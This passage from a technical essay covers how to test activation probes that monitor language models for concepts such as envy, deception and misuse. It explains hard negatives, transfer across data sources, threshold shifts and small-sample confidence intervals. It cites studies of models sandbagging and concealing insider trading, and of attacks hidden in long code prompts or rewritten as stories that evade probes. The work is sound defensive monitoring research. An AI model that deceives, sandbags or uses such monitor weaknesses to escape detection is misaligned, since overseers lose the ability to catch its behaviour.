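Missing many of the passages that contain both emotions is a more serious problem. Suppose that 30% of real envy passages also contain jealousy or resentment, and that a retrained probe detects 95% of the passages with envy alone but only 50% of the mixed ones. Its recall on real text would be 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.50, or about 0.82. If all the positives in the test showed envy alone, the developer would still measure 0.95. Mislabelled hard negatives have a similar effect, because each envious passage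 labelled "jealousy, not envy" trains the probe to reject a real positive. It is safer to drop doubtful passages from training and keep them in a separate part of the test.

A retrained probe may also have learned to reject only the siblings it was trained on. To check this, the developer can train the probe to reject jealousy and resentment, test it on gloating and wounded pride, then repeat the experiment with different siblings held out. If the probe flags 5% of passages about the siblings used in training but 50% of those about the held-out siblings, it hasn't learned to distinguish envy from related emotions in general.

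Evidence from a related kind of model suggests that hard negatives can improve some abilities without improving others. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (Mohr, Dujany and colleagues, 2026) studied models that turn a sentence into a single vector for searching. Before retraining, the main model tended to rate a negated definition of a term as a closer match than the correct definition (AUROC 0.470). Retraining with hard negatives raised the AUROC to 0.980 but didn't improve the models' ranking of correct answers in a search. This retraining changed the models themselves, whereas training a probe leaves the monitored model unchanged, so a probe can't learn to use a distinction that the model's activations don't contain.

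### Can a linear probe separate siblings?

For many concepts, the activations seem to contain the distinctions between siblings. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) tested whether the middle layers of four models show which category an item belongs to. They computed a direction for each category and assigned each item to the category whose direction matched its activations best. In Llama 3.1 8B, this method correctly assigned 52% of research topics, 68% of locations and 93% of organisations.

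Some mistakes confused sibling categories. The method placed Leping, a Chinese city, in India, but correctly identified the higher levels as Eastern Asia and Asia. It also made the opposite mistake, correctly identifying a dolphin as a cetacean but then classing it as a fish. So the broader category isn't always easier to recover, although the general pattern Nava and Wyart describe suggests it would be.

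How the direction is found also matters. Sakata and colleagues derived theirs from a linear approximation of how the model gets from an item to its category. When they instead averaged the activations of a category's members, accuracy for locations fell from 68% to 41%. An envy probe may therefore do badly on sibling concepts because its direction is poor, even though the model represents the difference. But they used items that the models could already categorise correctly in a multiple-choice test, and city names are less ambiguous than scenes about feelings, so accuracy may be lower for envy.

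Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes that a model represents a concept as a combination of attributes, each with its own direction and threshold. For example, something counts as a bird of prey only if it passes the thresholds for both "bird" and "hunter". Geometrically, each threshold is a flat surface with the attribute present on one side, and the concept is the region where all these sides overlap. Xiong reports evidence for this structure in the vectors that language models compute for WordNet terms, including animals, plants, food and events.

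If envy has this structure, a single linear probe can misclassify passages because it adds evidence together. Suppose envy requires displeasure, another person's advantage and a wish for that advantage, each with a strength from 0 to 3. Mild envy, with a strength of 1 for each, totals 3. A furious complaint about a rival's advantage, with strengths of 3, 1 and 0, totals 4, though the speaker doesn't want what the rival has. Any threshold low enough to catch the mild envy will also flag the complaint. Changing the weights can fix this case, but then a passage missing a different attribute causes the same problem. Three probes, one for each attribute, could classify all these passages correctly if the monitor raised an alert only when every score passed its threshold.

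However, the model may combine the attributes itself in a later layer and represent the result in one direction, as it did with "not" and the sentiment words in Leung's experiment. A linear probe on that layer would be enough, and a developer can check for this by comparing linear probes from different layers on the sibling test.

Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, tried to break an emotion into parts in this way. They studied the jealousy people feel when someone outperforms them, using eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They computed one direction for the other person's superiority and another for how much the area of comparison matters to the jealous person's self-image, then removed the overlap between them. As a control, they computed a direction for the day of the week, which shouldn't affect jealousy.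 They conclude that the models represent jealousy as a weighted sum of the two factors. But their own theory treats superiority as a precondition for jealousy, and a weighted sum can be high without it. A probe based on the sum could flag someone who had failed at something important to them when nobody else had succeeded.

Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to choose among 15 emotions, so each emotion served as a negative for the others. It was right 71% of the time on held-out dialogues in which speakers expressed their emotion naturally, compared with 7% by chance. Emotions are evidently largely separable, but an envy probe's 95% against unrelated passages is still a poor predictor of its score on such a test.

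### When people disagree about the boundary

Shou and Guan use "envy" and "jealousy" interchangeably for the feeling they study. They acknowledge the traditional distinction but cite the psychologists Salovey and Rodin, who argue that most people don't observe it in everyday speech. Someone who writes "I'm so jealous of your kitchen" isn't afraid of losing anything to a rival. That message probably counts as envy under Abdelwahab and colleagues' definition, provided it expresses some discontent, but it would be a hard negative under a definition based on the word used.

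A developer therefore can't decide how to label sibling concepts from their names alone. If annotators applying the written definition still disagree about most passages near a boundary, there is little point in penalising a probe for errors there. The developer could merge the two concepts and say that the probe detects envy or jealousy about another person's advantage, which is less specific than "envy" but a claim the labels can support.

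Another option is to replace the disputed question with one that is easier to check. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes tests that ask a model a factual question in a neutral setting and then again under pressure to give a different answer. The tests check whether the second answer contradicts the first, without having to decide whether a contradiction is a lie or an inconsistency. For envy, annotators might record whether a person wants something someone else has and whether they are unhappy about lacking it. Both labels remain useful if the developer later changes the definition of envy.

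### Deception and its relatives

Concepts closely related to deception include varieties of it, such as white lies, bluffs and concealment. They also include fiction and role-play, which involve saying things that aren't true but don't usually deceive anyone. If a probe is trained on lies and facts, its negatives contain no fiction or role-play.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with Mistral-7B in which a probe for dishonesty had a serious problem with false positives. The experimenter trained a linear probe on true statements that the model processed under instructions to be honest or dishonest. The probe recognised lies in answers to new requests and tended to flag answers that the model had made up, but it also flagged short stories, correct code and correct arithmetic. It reacted much more strongly to a simple sum about dollars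 when the dollars were replaced with an invented currency, though the model still got the answer right. The probe seemed to detect that the model was doing something other than recalling a fact.

The experimenter then added fiction to the training data as a hard negative, pairing each lie once with a fact and once with a piece of fiction. The retrained probe stopped flagging fiction and still detected requested lies, but it raised as many false alarms as before on code and reasoning, which were not in the new training data. It had learned to exclude fiction without learning what distinguishes lying from other activities. Holding out a sibling concept is meant to reveal this failure.

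Logistic regression found a direction that separated lies from both facts and fiction, but two simpler methods, including one that used the difference between the class averages, did not. As in the toy example, a large difference that isn't specific to the concept can dominate an average. The exact error rates matter less than the failure to generalise from fiction to code, because the test sets were small, several with about 20 prompts of each kind, and because a probe on another model, Phi-3, raised few false alarms but missed more lies.

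Natarajan and colleagues tried narrower probes instead of adding more negatives. They took 16 types of deception from a published taxonomy, including bluffing, evasion, forgery and white lies. For each type, they had a language model write one instruction to be honest and one to deceive in that way. They then trained a probe on Gemma 2 9B to identify which of the two instructions preceded a factual statement. They left out the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe would pick up the effect of the instruction before the statement was complete enough to be true or false.

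On ten existing deception datasets, a general probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. Choosing the best narrow probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this is an upper limit because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe after seeing its result on that dataset. To see how stable the choice was, they split each dataset in two and chose the best probe on one half. That probe was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so some of the advantage is real.

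Natarajan and colleagues also tested all 16 probes on generated examples of every type. The matching probe beat the general one for 12 types and was among the top three for 8, compared with 3 expected by chance. But several probes did well on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, whether or not they were trained for them. The scores of six probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, were strongly correlated with one another (0.84 to 0.97). Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the narrow probes partly detect an intention to deceive that all the types share. Because the examples were generated from instructions to deceive or not to deceive, the shared signal may also partly reflect the instruction, as with Kumar's probes.

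The table also gives limited evidence about whether a probe can distinguish one type of deception from another, because each test set contrasted a single type with honest answers. A probe for deception in general could do well in every column. Testing whether a probe for bluffing is specific to bluffing would require examples of bluffing as positives and examples of the other types as negatives.

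In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that a model's activations contain many directions related to truth, ranging from ones that apply across most subjects to ones that apply to only one. This would explain why both general and narrow probes can work. Their probes worked across most kinds of truth, including scientific and ethical claims, but failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Under this view, the training examples determine which direction a probe finds, and a poor result for one probe doesn't show that the model lacks a better direction.

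Which confusions matter depends on what the monitor is for. If a company wants to catch every kind of deception, it matters little that its concealment probe also flags bluffs. But reviewers would waste a lot of time if the probe flagged stories, as Natarajan and colleagues' general probe often did. Their probe also flagged a truthful answer about aircraft safety from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, with instructions that encouraged it to protect Boeing's reputation. A narrower probe, trained on instructions to tell outright lies, correctly classified the answer as honest. For a company monitoring for deception, the most important hard negatives would be stories, role-play and honest answers given under pressure to lie.

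## Testing the probe on data from other sources

An envy probe could correctly reject every generated passage about jealousy and still fail on messages that people type on their phones, because passages from the same generator share stylistic patterns. A developer can check for this with a transfer test, which measures how well a probe trained on data from one source works on data from another.

### A ladder of tests

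It helps to move away from the training data in steps.

| Test data | What changes | What may stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| A new prompt, same generator | The situations and phrasing that the first prompt encouraged | The generator's habits |
| A new generator | Stock phrases and typical length | The developer's idea of a typical case |
| A new format or style | Layout, tone or number of speakers | The way the examples got their labels |
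| An existing dataset | Authors, topics and often the definition of the concept | The judge that labelled the examples |
| The monitored model's own output | The model now produces the behaviour itself | The instructions that prompt the behaviour |
| Real traffic | Everything, including how common the concept is | Nothing the developer controls |

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical envy probe trained it on third-person office scenes written by one model. The developer might test it first on family scenes from the same model, then on diary entries, advice-forum posts and messages to the deployed chatbot. Testing on the monitored model's own output matters only if the probe will monitor that output.

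The early steps are less realistic but easier to interpret. If the probe fails on diary entries by the same generator, the format is the likely cause, but a failure on real traffic could have almost any cause. Few messages in real traffic express envy, so we can use a random sample to estimate how often the probe raises false alarms, but not how much envy it misses.

Kramár and colleagues trained their cyber-misuse probes partly on ordinary requests from one Google product and tested them on coding requests from another. None of the probes flagged more than 1.9% of those coding requests. To measure missed attacks, they needed separate sets of attack prompts. Security experts had selected and labelled some of these prompts, and a model had generated others.

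Changing the generator can greatly affect a probe's performance even when the prompt stays the same. Checkervarty gave four models the same general prompt for examples of replies that do or don't follow an instruction. Probes trained on 590 examples from GPT-OSS-120B had an average AUROC of 0.67 on outside data, compared with 0.79 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Mixing examples from different generators helps only sometimes. For high-stakes situations, probes trained on 50 examples from each of the four models beat those trained on the best single model's examples on all four test sets. For instruction-following, probes trained on the mix did worse than those trained on Llama-3.3-70B's examples alone on four of six test sets.

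### Comparing the score with a ceiling

If a probe scores 0.71 on a new source, its training examples may have been poor, or the monitored model's activations may not contain the distinction. To help tell which, the developer trains the same kind of probe on labelled examples from the new source and tests it on other examples from that source. The new probe's score is the ceiling. If it is high, this kind of probe can sort these examples, so most of the original probe's shortfall must come from its training data.

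Checkervarty made this comparison for three concepts on 14 test sets, which contained 6,462 conversations in all. Four sets tested for high-stakes situations, using chatbot conversations, medical transcriptions, dialogues between doctors and patients, and records of a model using software tools. Another four tested for replies that could harm a person, and six for replies that follow the user's instruction. Each of the six covers a different failure:

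- refusing a harmless request
- answering according to a stereotype
- relying on an old document after the user has supplied a new one
- contradicting a document
- embellishing a text
- repeating the answer to an earlier question

The probes used layer 32 of Gemma-3-27B-IT. Checkervarty trained them on 10 to 590 generated examples, with eight random draws at each size. The general prompt gave the generator a definition of the concept and one example, and the detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. The table shows the AUROC at 590 examples, averaged over the four generators.

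| Concept | General prompt | Detailed prompt | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Harmful reply | 0.89 | 0.89 | at least 0.98 |
| Instruction followed | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The last column shows that better examples could raise the probe's score by as much as 0.27. Without it, a developer might conclude that the model doesn't represent whether a reply follows an instruction.

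Even the general-prompt scores depended partly on the target data, because Checkervarty used a separate set of labelled conversations from the same sources to decide when to stop training each probe. A developer who has only generated text couldn't do this and might get lower scores.

A ceiling can also be too high or too low as a guide to what better training data could achieve. It will be too low if the developer has few examples from the new source. When Checkervarty trained instruction-following probes on conversations from the test sources, the average AUROC was 0.79 with 80 examples and 0.97 with 300, so a ceiling based on 80 examples would have been far too low.

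A probe trained on the new source will score too high if that source has leaks or systematic label errors, because the probe can learn them. In one of the harmful-reply sets, the harmful conversations came from attempts to provoke a model into bad behaviour and the harmless ones from ordinary chats. Wang and colleagues' data had a similar weakness. Checkervarty had Claude Opus 5 audit contested labels in this harmful-reply set, and it rejected about a sixth of them, mostly because they reflected what the user had asked rather than what the model had replied. Probes trained on detailed-prompt examples averaged only 0.74 on this set. Faulty labels may explain some of that shortfall, since a probe that judged the replies correctly would be marked wrong where the label reflected the request instead.

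Before concluding that the probe is at fault, a developer should read a sample of its errors on the new source and check the labels against the written definition. This is especially important with an existing dataset, whose labels may follow a different definition of the concept.

### Whether one kind of text covers another

Checkervarty explains the poor instruction-following scores by arguing that training a probe on one kind of failure does little to prepare it for the others. To test this, the study compared how quickly probes improved when trained on the kind of failure in the test set with how quickly they improved when trained on a mixture of all the kinds. It measured speed by the number of examples a probe needed to reach half of its eventual improvement.

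| Concept | Examples of the same kind | Examples from the whole mixture | Share of the gain without the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 7 | 8 | 95% |
| Harmful reply | 7 | 18 | 90% |
| Instruction followed | 11 | 117 | 67% |

All figures are medians for generated training examples. When the training examples were the same kind as the test examples, the probe learned instruction-following almost as easily as the other concepts. But a mixture of six kinds contains few examples of any one kind, and examples of the other kinds worked poorly in their place. For the concept of high-stakes situations, it hardly mattered which kinds the probe trained on.

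A probe trained on one dataset may fail on another, even if training on the second dataset works for the first. In the experiments with conversations from the test sources, a probe trained on unjustified refusals was close to chance on the other five instruction-following sets, but probes trained on the other five achieved 85% of the possible gain on refusals. The refusals came from templates, so a probe could identify them by their wording alone, which would not help it detect a reply that contradicts a document.

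A developer can measure coverage without any outside data by training a probe on one generated kind and testing it on the others. Checkervarty suggests using the result to estimate how many more examples a mixture needs:

multiplier = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

K is the number of kinds and T is the AUROC on the other kinds. The multiplier is 1 when T is 1, because every kind covers the rest, and K when T is 0.5, because no kind helps with any other. With six kinds and a T of 0.80, the multiplier is 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.20 = 3. The formula came within a factor of two of the measured multiplier on 12 of the 14 sets when the examples came from the test sources, but on only 8 of 13 when a model generated them.

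One reason may be that the different kinds of generated conversation are more alike than they seem. The next table gives the median AUROC of probes trained on one kind of conversation and tested on data outside that kind. "Collected" examples come from the same sources as the outside test sets.

| Training examples | Test examples | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | Other generated kinds | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
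| Collected | Other collected kinds | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Generated | Outside test sets | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Collected | Outside test sets | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

Scores fall by 0.11 to 0.21 between the top two rows, but both the training and the test data change, so the comparison can't show which caused the fall. The collected examples might be worse for training or harder to classify. The fall therefore doesn't measure how much worse probes trained on generated text do on real conversations.

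Judging by the bottom two rows, most of the fall seems to come from harder test data. Scores for the probes trained on generated examples fell by 0.13 to 0.18 when only the test data changed. Replacing the generated training examples with collected ones made a smaller difference on the outside test sets, from a loss of 0.03 to a gain of 0.07. Testing across kinds of generated examples would have made all three concepts look easier to transfer than they were.

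These figures still don't show why the outside sets are harder. The generated kinds may share patterns typical of a model's writing, which a probe can use across all of them. The collected conversations may also have more varied formats or less reliable labels. People didn't write all of the collected text, since the tool-use records are synthetic and some replies in other sets come from templates or models. A cleaner experiment would have people and a model write examples for the same situations, in the same format, and have the same annotators label both.

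### A shifted threshold or a lost ranking

A probe can fail on a new source even though it still ranks positives above negatives. Its scores may all be lower there, perhaps because the texts are longer, so that almost none exceed the old threshold. The developer can fix this by lowering the threshold. If the probe no longer ranks the examples correctly, no threshold will work well.

The scores in this example are invented. In every row, the envy probe flags a passage if its score is above 0.5.

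| Source | Scores with envy | Scores without envy | F1 at 0.5 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out generated passages | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Forum posts, threshold shifted | 0.60, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Forum posts, ranking lost | 0.60, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

On both sets of forum posts, the probe detects one in four envious posts and flags none of the posts without envy, so its F1 is 0.40. In the set where only the threshold has shifted, lowering it to 0.25 gives a perfect F1. The probe no longer ranks envious posts above the others in the second set, so the best F1 at any threshold is 0.73, which requires flagging three of the four posts without envy.

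A developer should therefore report both the AUROC and the error rates at the old threshold for each new source. If the AUROC is high but the error rates are bad, the next step is to choose a new threshold on some of the new examples and measure the errors on the rest. When the concept is rare, unlabelled traffic may be enough to choose the threshold, for example by setting it so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary messages. The developer still needs labelled positives to measure how many the probe catches at that threshold.

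The developer should also avoid relying on an average AUROC over several sources. A probe could have an AUROC of 1 on every source and still need a different threshold for each, which is a problem for a monitor that can't tell where a message came from. McKenzie and colleagues had a related problem because their probe's scores were poorly calibrated (they didn't work reliably as probabilities). To select the least certain cases to send to a language model, they chose scores near the median instead of near 0.5.

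#### Long prompts to Gemini

Length caused some of the largest failures that Kramár and colleagues found. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts with harmful requests hidden in large amounts of code. The ordinary long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
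| Attention, a weighted average with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention in training, highest-scoring tokens in use | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging scores across a prompt dilutes a short harmful request. If 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt are harmful, they make up about one part in 9,000 of a plain average. Taking the highest score instead makes false positives more likely on longer prompts, because they contain more harmless tokens that could score highly.

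The table gives each error rate at a single threshold, so it doesn't show whether the attention probe still tended to score attacks above ordinary prompts. The probe caught 12% of the attacks and flagged essentially none of the ordinary prompts, which is consistent with any AUROC from about 0.12 to 1. If the surrounding code has almost the same average score in every prompt, attacks may still score slightly higher, and a lower threshold would catch them. If that average varies between prompts by more than a harmful request can change it, the probe can no longer reliably rank attacks above ordinary prompts. An AUROC computed only on long prompts would measure how well the probe still separates the two.

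Training on long prompts fixed the problem but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The ten-token design did nearly as well on long prompts without any long training examples. So a probe's design can sometimes let it handle a format that its training data never included.

Training the attention probe on long prompts did little to help it with some other kinds of data. It still missed 29% of attacks that developed over several turns, although its training data included such conversations, and 36% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Language-model monitors also had trouble with these attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% of the multi-turn attacks and 21% of the rewritten ones.

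### Deception probes on new datasets

Deception probes have produced both very good and very bad transfer results. Goldowsky-Dill et al. (2025, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*) trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B on simple examples, such as factual statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest. They tested the probes on the model's own responses in more realistic situations, including sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and concealing insider trading. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

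These results are strong because the tests differ greatly from the training examples. But the 1% false positive rate applies only to ordinary chat, not to hard negatives such as fiction.

A later replication used the same responses but ran them through five smaller open models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. It trained each probe on the roleplaying, insider trading or sandbagging dataset. On held-out examples from the same dataset, the average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. Across 30 tests on a different dataset from the one used in training, AUROC averaged 0.468.

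The average includes some very low scores. Probes trained on roleplaying had AUROCs of 0.16 to 0.27 on sandbagging, so they usually ranked the honest responses as more deceptive. The remaining 25 tests averaged about 0.52, so transfer was poor even without these reversals. Differences in format may be partly responsible, since the roleplaying responses were free-form dialogues and the sandbagging responses were answers to multiple-choice questions. Within the sandbagging dataset, even the smallest model's probe had an AUROC of at least 0.99, which suggests that the dataset contains an easy shortcut.

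The replication shows that a probe can work well within one deception dataset without detecting anything that dataset shares with another. It doesn't refute the original result, because it used different training data, much smaller models, and text that those models hadn't written. A small model may represent little about why another model gave a wrong answer.

Kumar found similar failures using responses that the monitored models had written themselves. This table gives the AUROC for the largest model, Gemma 3 27B. The belief dataset contains answers that contradict what the model seems to believe.

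| Trained on | Instructed lies | Roleplay | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Roleplay | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Reversing the probe's scores would raise the AUROC from 0.15 to 0.85. But a developer would need labels from the new source to know that the scores need reversing, and a reversal that helps on one source could ruin the results on another.

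How well a probe transfers also depends on the model. On Gemma 3 4B, the probe trained on roleplay transferred fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.87 on instructed lies and 0.85 on contradicted beliefs. A developer who upgrades the monitored model therefore has to repeat the transfer tests, even if the probe's training data and design stay the same.

The probes may transfer poorly because different datasets need probes on different layers. Kumar tested this by retraining on the layer that worked best for the target dataset. For the 27B model, the average AUROC fell slightly, from 0.602 to 0.574, which counts against the layer explanation. However, the 0.602 should equal the average of the six cross-dataset scores in the table, which is 0.42, and this unexplained difference weakens the evidence.

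#### Changing only the style

Kumar also asked the models to answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a child and a robot, and used these answers to test probes trained on instructed lies. Each style had 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers. The average AUROC was 0.65 for the 1B model, 0.76 for 4B, 0.61 for 12B and 0.49 for 27B, compared with at least 0.99 for answers in the ordinary style.

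The next experiment added examples in four styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. The new probe for the 27B model averaged 0.983 on styles left out of its training data, compared with 0.49 in the earlier experiment. The two experiments used different layers, so the increase can't be attributed to the varied training styles alone.

| 27B probe, average on the same four unseen styles | AUROC |
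|---|---|
| Ordinary training, layer 27 | 0.485 |
| Ordinary training, layer 34 | 0.921 |
| Training with four other styles, layer 34 | 0.983 |

Changing the styles in the training data accounts for a gain of 0.062, and most of the remaining gain seems to come from the change of layer. The ordinary 4B probe also did much better in the second experiment, averaging 0.92 on these four styles, up from 0.78. Varied training data helped in both models, most of all with sarcastic answers, but its effect is smaller than the headline comparison suggests.

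The 27B probe at layer 27 had an AUROC of 1.000 on ordinary held-out answers, so that test gave no reason to avoid the layer. When several layers do well on held-out examples, a developer could choose among them by testing them on a second source, and keep a third source for the final score.

Even a score of 0.983 on unseen styles doesn't show that the probe detects deception. It may still detect only the instruction to deceive, which remains when the style changes. A transfer test can rule out only shortcuts that are absent from the new source.

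### When generated training data works

McKenzie and colleagues' results are good evidence that training a probe on generated examples can be enough for useful transfer. They trained probes on messages generated by GPT-4o and tested them on six outside datasets, most of which contained natural text, including medical notes, mental-health posts and attempts to misuse a chatbot. They did not use two of the six when choosing the probe's design. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, similar to that of medium-sized language models trained or prompted for the same task.

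GPT-4o wrote the training examples and labelled the test sets, so the probes may partly reproduce GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes. The researchers acknowledge this and report that human labels agreed substantially with GPT-4o's. They also removed ambiguous conversations from the tests, which probably raised the scores. The result still has some value because the test text came from very different sources. It also fits Checkervarty's finding that one kind of high-stakes conversation covers most of the others.

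A probe with an AUROC above 0.91 can still miss many high-stakes conversations. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected only 43% of them, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They recommend using probes as a first filter that sends uncertain cases to a more compute-intensive monitor.

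A few examples from the new source can help a lot. Adding just 32 labelled conversations to a probe's training improved its performance, and with more, the probe outperformed Llama-3.3-70B used as a prompted monitor. Even with 256 conversations from the new source, a probe first trained on generated text did better than one trained on the new conversations alone.

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* tests spam probes trained on even fewer real positives, between 1 and 10 spam emails, along with either an equal number of ordinary emails or 1,750 of them. Using all 1,750 raised the AUROC on other emails by an average of 0.045 for the five best types of probe. In a similar test for dishonesty, with 340 negatives, the gain was 0.055.

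The extra negatives helped less with transfer. When the spam probes trained on emails were tested on text messages, the larger set of ordinary emails raised the AUROC by only 0.012 and lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate by 0.031. Training on ordinary emails presumably helps a probe recognize other ordinary emails, but is of limited help with text messages.

Adding a small number of generated positives helped. When examples from GPT-4o-mini roughly doubled the number of positives, the probes improved about as much as they would have with twice as many real positives. When generated examples increased the number of positives to 10 or 20 times the original, performance got worse. The researchers suspect that the probes began to fit the generator's style. Some of the generated emails were also very similar to one another. Spam is an easy concept for current models, so these results may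 not carry over to deception.

When a developer adds examples from a new source to the training data, the remaining examples from that source become an ordinary held-out set. They now resemble the training data, so they no longer test transfer. If the envy probe trains on 50 forum posts, a high score on other posts from the same forum is weak evidence of how well it will do on private messages. To test transfer, the developer needs to keep at least one source out of both training and the choice of layer and threshold.

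## Pass marks, small test sets and rare concepts

A developer with sound labels, careful examples and good results on new sources can still accept a bad probe. The test may contain too few passages to measure the probe's error rates, or the developer may have tried several probes and kept the one that scored best by luck. The concept may also be much rarer in real text than in the test, so a probe with an excellent F1 on the test can have a very poor F1 on real text.

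### What 20 test passages can measure

HatCat is an open-source project that Possum Hodgkin created to detect and steer concepts in a language model while it writes. Its *lens-gemma-3-4b-first-light-v1* pack has 7,947 probes for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. The concepts range from physical objects to deception and sycophancy. Each probe is a small neural network trained on 50 positive and 50 negative examples and tested on 20 of each. The pack's card gives no pass mark, so the 0.85 in the calculations below is only an example.

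Suppose one of these probes flags 1 of its 20 negatives. Its measured false positive rate is 5%, but another 20 passages might easily have produced no false positives, or three. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. If the probe flags a share q of n negatives, the ends of the interval are

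(q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 1 in 20, this gives (0.05 + 0.096 ± 0.135) / 1.192, or about 1% to 24%. A monitor with a false positive rate of 1% might be usable, while one with a rate of 24% would be hopeless, and this test can't tell them apart. Even a probe that flags none of its 20 negatives could have a true rate as high as 16%.

| Negatives tested | Flagged | Measured rate | 95% interval |
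|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 5% | 1% to 24% |
| 100 | 5 | 5% | 2% to 11% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 4% to 7% |

Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, the Wald interval, which is q ± z√(q(1 − q)/n). For 1 in 20 it runs from −5% to 15%, and for 0 in 20 it has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the probe never raises a false alarm. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested several methods on simulated data. With fewer than 50 examples and a high true rate, 95% Wald intervals often contained that rate less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less. The Wilson interval and two similar methods did much better.

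F1 needs a different calculation because it isn't a simple proportion. Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, get round this by first calculating

F* = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

F* is the share of true positives among all the passages that either contain the concept or get flagged. Because F* is a proportion, the developer can compute a Wilson interval for it and convert each end with F1 = 2F*/(1 + F*). For example, a probe that catches 17 of 20 positives and flags 3 of 20 negatives has an F1 of 0.85. Its F* is 17/23, and the 95% interval for its F1 runs from 0.70 to 0.93. (The interval is approximate, because the method treats the number of positives as random and this test fixes it at 20.) The lower end is barely above the 0.67 that a probe would get by flagging everything.

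The invented envy probe was tested on more passages, 100 of each kind. The interval for its F1 of 0.96 is narrow, from 0.93 to 0.98, but the interval for its false positive rate on unrelated passages runs from 0.6% to 7%. That twelvefold range matters a great deal when envy is rare.

A developer could require the whole interval to lie above the pass mark. With 20 passages of each kind, a probe could then make at most one error in 40. A probe with a true recall of 0.95 and a true false positive rate of 0.05 would pass only about 40% of the time, so the stricter rule would reject most good probes along with the bad ones. A larger test is a better solution. According to Anglin, measuring a recall of about 0.90 to within 5 percentage points takes around 140 positives, and to within 2.5 points takes around 550. For precision, the relevant sample size is the number of passages the probe flags.

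These figures assume that the passages are independent, which passages from the same prompt or scenario often aren't. If a probe fails on one story about a jealous gardener, it may well fail on nine others. Anglin describes a standard correction, which divides the number of passages by

1 + ρ(B − 1)

where B is the number of passages per scenario and ρ measures how similar the probe's results are within a scenario, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 100 envy passages from 10 scenarios and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the test is worth only about 53 independent passages. Generating more passages from the same 10 scenarios would add very little.

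### Trying again until the probe passes

A confidence interval applies only to a single probe that the developer chose before seeing the test results. *Beyond Anatomy*, a 2026 paper about classifying autism from brain scans, calculates a Wilson interval of 86.3% to 98.3% for a classifier that is right on 57 of 60 people. It warns that the interval doesn't account for how the researchers selected the model.

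Selection can have a large effect when the test is small. Suppose a probe has a true recall of 0.80 and a true specificity (the share of negatives it leaves unflagged) of 0.80. Its true F1 on a balanced test is 0.80, so it should fail a pass mark of 0.85. But the numbers of hits and false alarms vary between samples of 40 passages. The probe would pass if it caught 17 of the 20 positives with up to 3 false alarms, for example, or 18 with up to 4. Adding up the probabilities of all the passing combinations gives it about a 25% chance of passing.

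| True recall and specificity | Passes on the first attempt | At least once in 5 attempts | At least once in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2% | 9% | 32% |
| 0.80 | 25% | 76% | Over 99% |
| 0.90 | 87% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

If a probe has probability a of passing a test once, its chance of passing at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ. If all 7,947 probes in a pack the size of HatCat's had true recall and specificity of 0.80, about 1,950 would pass the first time. If the developer retrained and retested each failure up to four times, about 6,000 would pass in total, even if retraining improved none of them. With 200 test passages of each kind, each probe's chance of passing on the first attempt would be under 1%.

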